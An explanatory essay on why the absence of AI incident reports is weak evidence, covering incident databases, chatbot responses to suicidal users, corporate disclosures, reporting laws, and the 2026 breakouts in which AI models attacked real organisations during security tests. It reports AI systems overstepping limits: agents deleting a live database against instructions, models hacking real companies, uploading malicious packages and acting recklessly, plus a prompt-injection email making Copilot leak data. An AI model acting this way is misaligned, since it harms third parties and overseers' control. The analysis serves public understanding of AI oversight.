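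*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three collections and removed duplicates and reports without actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor.

All three depend mainly on journalists. If no newspaper has written about essay-marking software, Ben will probably find nothing in any of them, and searching all three will tell him little more than searching one. He also can't compare them to work out how much they miss, for the same reason that this doesn't work with two lists of police killings compiled from the same news. The OECD says its entries are likely to be only a subset of the incidents and hazards worldwide.

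### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident has to pass to get into a public database. The filters resemble the steps of a reporting chain, and any one of them could keep out an incident involving the essay software.

The first is *detection*, which means somebody has to be able to notice the harm. Each child at the school sees only her own marks. Somebody would have to compare several hundred essays to notice that one group does slightly worse than it should.

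The second is *attribution*, meaning that somebody has to recognise the harm as a failure of AI. A teacher who notices the lower marks may conclude that these children write less well. Attribution can be especially hard with AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. If an agent orders the wrong thing, its user may think that she gave it poor instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that investigators would need records of what the agent did and how it reasoned. Existing databases usually lack these records because they rely on public information.

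*Recording* comes third. Somebody has to record the harm, and the record has to survive. If the school keeps the marks but throws away the essays, nobody can check the marking.

The next step is *disclosure*, when the record reaches someone who reports it. The school chose the software, so it might not want to publicize a problem with it. A parent could go to a newspaper, but these children's parents may be less confident than others about complaining in the local language.

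The fifth filter is *capture*. The database has to pick up the report, and a story in a small Portuguese newspaper may never reach any of the 123 regular contributors. The last filter is *scope*. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event", and an editor could reasonably doubt whether a slight bias over several years is an event.

If each filter let through 70% of such cases, only about 12% would get into the database. Mengesha and colleagues judge which kinds of harm are likely to get through, though they don't measure these probabilities. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user is very likely to get in if it spreads on social media and the company issues a statement. So is a fatal self-driving car crash, because a regulator will investigate it. Cases of bias that end up in court have a moderate chance. A harm has a low chance if it is slow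 and spread over many people, especially if they are poor or live outside the English-speaking world. Their example is a credit-scoring system that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the company eventually replaces the system without anyone naming the problem.

The essay software is much more like the credit-scoring system than like the crash. Ben's failure to find a report would have been good evidence that no self-driving school bus had killed a child, but it should hardly change his mind about what the teacher told him.

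### Twelve entries and four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues also tried to estimate what share of the cases of one harm appear in the databases. They asked how often a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them, in conversations where Americans seek support.

The researchers used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, and it found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 concern one person's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three report safety tests in which chatbots gave such responses. The other three describe general patterns: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on the platform Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide.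 One entry about a general pattern can represent thousands of cases, so the model estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

No public source gives the true number of such conversations, so they estimated it in three steps. First, they estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week from ChatGPT's worldwide user numbers, the share of its users who are American, and its share of web traffic to chatbots. This rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Second, they applied OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which gives about 12 million conversations in 2025. Third, they estimated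 from OpenAI's test results that ChatGPT responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That makes about 4 million conversations with bad responses in the year.

The estimate assumes that other chatbots have similar users and respond as ChatGPT does, and that the 0.15% was the same throughout both years. It counts a conversation twice if it continues into a second week. OpenAI ran its tests on conversations it described as challenging, so ChatGPT probably did better in ordinary ones, and the estimate may be too high. But chatbots that play a character and tend to agree with the user could well do worse than ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues allow for the estimate being off by a factor of two in either direction, which gives a range of 2 to 8 million. Even if their figure were a hundred times too high, there would have been 40,000 such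 conversations, compared with six individual entries.

The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how often the harm occurs. It can also mislead about whether a system is becoming more dangerous. Matching entries rose sixfold between 2024 and 2025, while the estimated number of bad conversations rose only from 2.4 to 4 million. The share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third because OpenAI improved its models. But more people were using chatbots, and journalists may have become more interested in the subject. It is uncertain whether chatbots were in fact becoming safer. After accounting for possible errors, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that chatbots were becoming safer per conversation while use grew, and a 10% probability that they were becoming more dangerous. In the remaining cases, the figures were too close to tell.

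But the database did show that the harm exists. Someone who checked it at the end of 2024 to see whether chatbots ever encourage suicidal thoughts would have found two entries. If chatbots did this at all often, it was reasonable to expect at least one entry, because, as with the faulty kettle, even a tiny chance of a report produces some reports when there are millions of cases. The number of entries was not a reasonable guide to how often it happened.

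By the same arithmetic, an empty search can be weak evidence that a harm hasn't occurred. In 2025 there was about one individual entry for every 670,000 bad conversations. If another harm were equally likely to be recorded and occurred in 100,000 conversations, there would be an 86% chance of finding no individual entry about it.

### Harms that never become events

Other people notice a suicide, and the family may sue. Many harms from the same chatbots never produce such an event. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children from the three databases and classified each by the harm to the child. The most common harm was sexualisation, mostly through fake images, with 316 incidents. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79.

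Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualisation is the more common problem. Emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up in private and rarely produces an event that a newspaper could report. Their list of possible harms also includes desensitisation, but none of the 1,331 incidents fell under it. This is hardly evidence that AI has desensitised no children, because it is hard to imagine a news report about one desensitised child.

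Two of their cases illustrate the difference. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The mistake was obvious within minutes, and there were witnesses. In the other case, a fourteen-year-old spent months in an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot and then died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues observe that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule. The databases include this boy because he died, and would not include a child who had a similar attachment but lost only sleep and a few friends.

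Waiting longer doesn't help much with harms like these, because no one will report them. Mengesha and colleagues suggest using surveys, or data from the companies that run the systems, when a harm is too private or too widespread for anyone to report case by case. Researchers can survey a thousand children about how they sleep, including those whose parents have noticed nothing.

### Missing denominators

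Even a complete list of incidents would not show how risky a system is, because it leaves out the times people used the system without trouble. Ten accidents in a hundred uses would look the same on the list as ten in a hundred million.

Kumar and colleagues faced this problem when they compiled a registry of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents between 2022 and September 2026. In one, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. In another, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, but nobody documented harm to any customer. The registry includes both events and records separately whether real harm occurred.

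| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack outside a test | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed by researchers or the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 184 of the 487 records, or 38%, involve real harm. That share depends mostly on who publishes, so it doesn't measure how often an agent's failures cause harm. If researchers had disclosed twice as many weaknesses and demonstrations, with harm equally rare among them, the share would have been about 24% without any agent being safer. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident, and people seldom report safeguards that worked. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that no count in their paper estimates how often agents fail.

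The last two rows of the table do suggest that silence about agents has some value as evidence. More than half of the records describe a hazard found before it was known to have hurt anyone. Security researchers build their reputations on such findings, so they gain by publishing them, as newspapers do. If many of them have examined a popular agent and none has reported a certain weakness, that is some evidence that the weakness isn't there. But they can only examine systems they have access to, and they have little reason to study whether essay-marking software is fair.

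### What companies disclose

The companies that make and use these systems know much more than journalists do. McGregor reports that after eight years they have not contributed to a shared collection of incidents in the way he hoped. He blames liability law. Engineers need a detailed, honest account of how a product hurt someone to prevent it from happening again, but the victim's lawyer would want to show that same account to a jury. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were awaiting the result. Companies do collect complaints and bug reports, and McGregor advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but it would not produce a public report that Ben could read.

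A company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission has to tell investors about its important risks, and it can be liable for misleading them. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether these companies' filings mention the kinds of harm their AI systems cause. They used language models to sort incidents, and passages from 18,229 filings, into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare filings from before and after the event.

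In half of these cases, the company never disclosed the type of risk, either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of *system failures*, such as false answers, security weaknesses and unreliable performance, but only 2% of *social system harms*, which include disinformation, surveillance and damage to the supply of reliable news. For example, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, but Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk before or afterwards.

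Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to the purpose of the filings. Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. A product failure can cost the company money, whereas harm to the public as a whole rarely gives any one person grounds to sue. Company size may matter too. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk for only 8 of 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of 72, perhaps because a single failure makes little difference to companies that large.

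Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But among social system harms, it was still 96% for incidents since the start of 2024. An investor can draw a modest conclusion if a company's latest filing doesn't mention unreliable AI products, but she can conclude almost nothing if it doesn't mention disinformation.

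Even the half counted as covered is a generous figure, because a filing only had to mention the right type of risk in general terms. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. When a filing had already mentioned the risk, the company usually left the passage unchanged after the incident or revised it without adding anything about that risk. The study also leaves out companies that file nothing with the Commission, such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Because every incident came from a news-based database, the study can't show how well filings cover harms that journalists missed.

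### What the law requires

Several laws now require companies to report AI incidents to the authorities, but they apply to few systems so far.

| Law | Who must report | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 August 2026, though the rules on high-risk systems start later |
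| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | January 2027 |

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) expected reports about high-risk systems from August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment in the summer of 2026 postponed the obligations for many of these systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover to 2 August 2028. The amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, doesn't postpone Article 73 but does postpone the section that defines which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone has to report under Article 73 before December 2027. Providers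 of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with their part of the Act.

If Ben lived in the EU, the essay software would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that assess what pupils have learned. But according to the amendment in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use in December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the Act did apply, the provider would have to report only "serious" incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues say the definition excludes many harms that people would ordinarily call serious. The two American laws are narrower still, covering catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model.

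Even if the provider filed a report, Ben probably would not see it. European companies will report to national authorities or to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues find no duty on either to publish the reports, and no requirement of public disclosure in the two American laws. Some incidents may still become public indirectly, because the AI Office must publish its decision when it finds that a company it supervises has broken the rules.

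These laws will therefore do more for officials than for the public. An official who receives no reports about a type of system can begin to draw conclusions, at least if companies obey the law. Ben can't tell whether the authorities have received no reports or fifty. He is in much the same position as the newspaper reader in 1970 who heard nothing from the CIA about an explosion in the Urals.

McGregor thinks governments should start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems. Governments have decades of experience sharing information about security flaws, and companies resist this less than they resist a public list of the people their products have hurt. But reports limited to security incidents would leave out the essay software.

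### How well do mature reporting systems work?

Even if governments required reports on every kind of AI system and published them all, many incidents might still go unreported, as happens with drug side effects. For decades, regulators in many countries have collected reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and drug companies. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that had measured what share of side effects go unreported. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

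So even in an established system that doesn't depend on journalists, only about 6% of side effects get reported. It can still reveal a common side effect, because somebody will report a few of the many cases, unless doctors always attribute the symptoms to the patient's illness.

The six individual entries for 4 million bad chatbot conversations can't be compared directly with six in a hundred, because a side effect is already an injury, whereas most of those conversations presumably led to no injury that anyone could have reported. A more useful difference is that drug regulators can find out roughly how many people take a drug, while for most AI systems, nobody outside the company knows how many people use them or for what.

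McGregor would like AI companies to copy aviation's culture of reporting. He writes that people in the industry report their own failures because they know the purpose is to prevent the next accident, not to punish anyone. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, NASA states that reports to its voluntary aviation system can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur or whether they are becoming more common. Official channels don't supply all the data, either. In 2021 a paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, noted that one of its expert groups got most of its incident data from manufacturers, international organisations, other safety bodies and the media.

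A better reporting system would therefore help Ben only if somebody had first noticed that the software was unfair. He could ask the school to check whether it is. Teachers could mark two hundred of the essays the software has marked, without knowing who wrote them, and the school could then see whether the software's marks are lower than the teachers' mainly for children who speak another language at home.

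## How soon do AI hazards become public?

Outsiders can't repeat the tests that AI companies run on their models before release, as Ben's school can re-mark its essays, so the public depends on the companies, the firms they hire, and anyone willing to talk to learn what happened. Cases from the summer of 2026 show how long this can take. Several developers found that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests, and most of the dates are now public.

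On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Suppose that on 29 July Clara, who follows AI news closely, wondered whether the same thing had happened at any other company. She had heard of no other case, and she thought she would have by now.

In fact at least eight other break-ins had already happened, at three companies. Anthropic announced three of them the next day.

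### What happened when

| Whose test | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (one incident) | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic (three incidents) | April or later | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google (three companies entered) | May | Late July | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
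| Meta (one company entered) | Probably May | Late July | By 5 August | *The Information* |
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 9–13 July | By 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part in it on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute, testing an Anthropic model | July | By 4 August | 4 August | The institute |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives most of the dates for the company's own incidents. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached at first had not noticed anything.

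All of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside firm, which the July post names as Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding, the tests had internet access, although the models' instructions said they did not. Irregular also tested models for Meta and Google. It later said that the same fault caused their incidents and that it had notified all affected developers in late July, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Meta's statement gave no date for its break-in, but *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places it in May.

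The attack on Hugging Face became public much faster than the others, probably because the victim noticed it. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face published an account on 16 July, five days before OpenAI named its own models as the attackers.

### What Clara could infer

Of the nine break-ins at the four companies, only the one at Hugging Face was public on 29 July. By 5 August five were public, and by 18 September all nine were. If a break-in had about a one in nine chance of being public on 29 July, a reader who thought one 20% likely and had heard nothing should have lowered that only to about 18%. On 5 August, with the chance at five in nine, the same reader should have lowered it from 20% to 10%.

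These fractions are rough. Eight of the nine break-ins came from the same fault at the same firm, so they are closer to two cases than to nine. Like Grimes's list of exposed secrets, this list leaves out anything that nobody has disclosed. If there were other break-ins, the true reporting probability was even lower. Clara couldn't have worked out any of this on 29 July, because the dates she needed came out later.

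Clara did have some signs that her coverage was poor. She knew that OpenAI had disclosed the attack later than its victim did. She might have read in Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's president had dodged journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July. On 29 July itself, Fortune noted that readers were still waiting for key dates. Since OpenAI was slow to explain an attack that its victim had already announced, Clara had little reason to expect prompt news of attacks that no victim had announced.

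OpenAI's disclosure also gave Clara a reason to raise her starting probability, because other companies were running similar tests on similar models. Anthropic treated the disclosure as a reason for suspicion and searched its records. It had received no complaints from victims and no warning from Irregular, and could have concluded from this that its own models had done nothing similar. Clara had no records to search, but she could have suspended judgement.

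She could still have drawn a narrower conclusion. If one of these tests had shut down a hospital's computers for a day, she would almost certainly have heard about the shutdown, though she might not have heard that an AI model caused it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, its model Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and the library's security system automatically removed it after about an hour. Apparently nobody connected the package with an AI test until Anthropic went through its records weeks or months later.

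### Nobody had looked

Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest April incident, but only six days to publish it. Even if the company had published everything it knew each evening, Clara would have heard nothing about the incident during those three months, because the company didn't yet know about it.

This makes it hard to apply Goldberg's sufficient-interval condition, which requires enough time for a source to discover the news, because nobody was steadily working towards this discovery. It came when it did because a different victim, Hugging Face, detected an attack by a different company's models. Otherwise, the April incidents might have stayed unknown for another year. The age of an event is therefore a poor guide to whether one should have heard about it. The oldest of the nine break-ins, from January, was among the last to become public.

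Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search, in July. The company explained in September that this search had covered only the tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and that another set turned out to have had access too. A reader of the July post could reasonably have guessed that a company that had just checked 141,006 runs would have found a fourth incident if there had been one, but those runs didn't include the other set of tests.

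Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using an automatic first stage to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding known cases again is a useful check, like Lightfoot's on Eusebius, but four is a small number. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and one that catches 80% would do so 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like before it designed the search. Its silence about a fifth incident is now much better evidence that there wasn't one than it was in July, though mostly because the search was so much wider.

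### Google's seven weeks

Google's delay was different. Irregular told the company about the episode in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it in September. Google's reason, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), was that it did not consider the episode an example of "misalignment", meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. Google said its model, Gemini, had mistaken real websites for part of the exercise and had stopped each time it realised its mistake. Google had made sure that the three companies knew.

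This reason for not publishing depends on Google having judged the incident correctly. A model that stops is less worrying than one that carries on, and publishing may seem unnecessary if the people affected have been warned, but Anthropic's experience suggests that a first judgement can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because its models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that description in September, after closer study led it to conclude that the models had acted recklessly and had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

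Google may be right that nothing was seriously wrong with Gemini. But it used that judgement as a reason not to publish, so outsiders had no chance to disagree.

By the middle of September, Google's silence had become slightly suspicious. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google was one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a lapse. In July, Anthropic had publicly urged other developers to search their records, and a developer that had searched and found nothing would have had good reason to say so. A reader who took Google's silence as a sign that its tests had gone well was therefore probably drawing the wrong conclusion, even from the evidence she had.

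Irregular's statements did not help such a reader either. In early August, when Meta's incident became public, Irregular said that there were "no current open issues", as ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reports. Irregular later said that it had already told Google about the Gemini incidents by then. The statement may have been true, since a fixed fault is no longer open, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that no other company was affected.

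### What journalists found

Journalists revealed two of the cases. *The Information*, relying on unnamed sources, reported Meta's break-in before Meta confirmed it, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported Google's. Without these stories, the public might have learned of the cases much later, or in Google's case might never have learned of it.

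Both stories came out after Irregular had told the developers, when people at several companies could talk. No reporter found any of the break-ins before the developer knew about it, though reporters can't read a company's test records. Journalism therefore shortens the time during which companies keep quiet about what they know, but does very little to reveal what they haven't noticed.

For the other cases, reporters mostly worked from what the organisations published. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) relies on Anthropic's post for its account of the search. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked which companies Claude had entered, and Anthropic declined to say. Ten newspaper reports of the Anthropic incidents are therefore in effect one source. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that Google has not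 named the three companies Gemini hacked or the version of Gemini involved.

This dependence is older than the present systems. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that nearly 60% of British news outlets' articles on AI were about the industry's products, announcements and initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, and reporters now cover AI far more, and often more critically. But companies still hold much of the information a reporter would want about an unreleased model.

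### Hearing of the incident before the hazard

Even after an incident is reported, it can take months to learn what hazard it revealed. Anthropic's July post described three break-ins and mentioned that one model had noticed signs of the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Anthropic did not report until September that stronger hints that the internet was real hardly changed what that model did. Someone who had read only the July post might have thought the remedy was to disconnect the tests from the internet.

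The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also published in stages. In its July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against a real software project. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this incident was unrelated to Irregular's mistake. The institute reported the incident on 4 August and said no harm resulted. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which describes replays of the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

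This finding matters more than the incident because it suggests that the model's behaviour didn't come only from a mistake about where it was. An institute whose job is to look for such things took about three months to get from the test to publication.

Some of the evidence was public before the incidents were. Anthropic says that it had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in system cards, the documents it publishes about the abilities and risks of its models. A careful reader could have known about the hazard in the spring, but would have underestimated it. Anthropic underestimated it too, and its checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. Outsiders learned in late August, from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

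### Letting outsiders in

When the public can't see the records, it helps if someone independent can. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack its models had carried out on Hugging Face. On the same day, according to Fortune, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the attack, so readers no longer had to rely only on OpenAI's account.

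METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic gave it access to test records from outside the period of the incidents and permission to hear confidential information from employees. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended if both sides agree. The arrangement was useful before METR had reached any conclusions because, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found the set of records that its own search had missed.

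An outside evaluator may see evidence that readers don't. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

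That reason may well be sincere, but it is hard for outsiders to judge. Readers still learned METR's conclusion and that it rests on evidence they can't see. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which nobody could have discovered from the report itself. But readers have to trust METR's reading of the missing evidence, and other researchers can't check it. Readers are still better off than Clara was in July, because she didn't know that anything was missing.

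Two companies have since made such access more permanent. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

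These terms affect what one can infer from an evaluator's silence. If METR's staff at Anthropic can look where they like and must leave out only narrow details, their silence about a serious incident should be fairly good evidence against one, once they have had time to look. But six people can't read 481 million records, so they will depend partly on the company's own searches. At OpenAI, an assessor's silence is no evidence against a hazard outside its agreed scope. Even within that scope, the assessor may be silent only because OpenAI has asked it to wait. To say that she would have heard by now, an outsider would need to know each assessor's scope and how long a delay OpenAI can ask for.

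### Employees who want to speak

Employees may need legal protection to repeat what they learn inside their company. California's SB 53, which requires some developers to report serious incidents, also forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for raising concerns. It protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also give these employees a way to report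 anonymously within the company.

The break-ins of 2026 were far below that threshold, so this part of the act would not have protected a Google engineer who wanted to tell a newspaper about them in August. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists in any case. It also wouldn't have covered an employee of Irregular, because it protects only the developers' own staff.

European law is broader in some respects. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including workers at a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects people who go to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or there is an imminent danger to the public. A whistleblower must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of the law. An engineer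 who thinks a model is more dangerous than her managers believe, but can't point to any rule they have broken, may have no protection if she tells a reporter.
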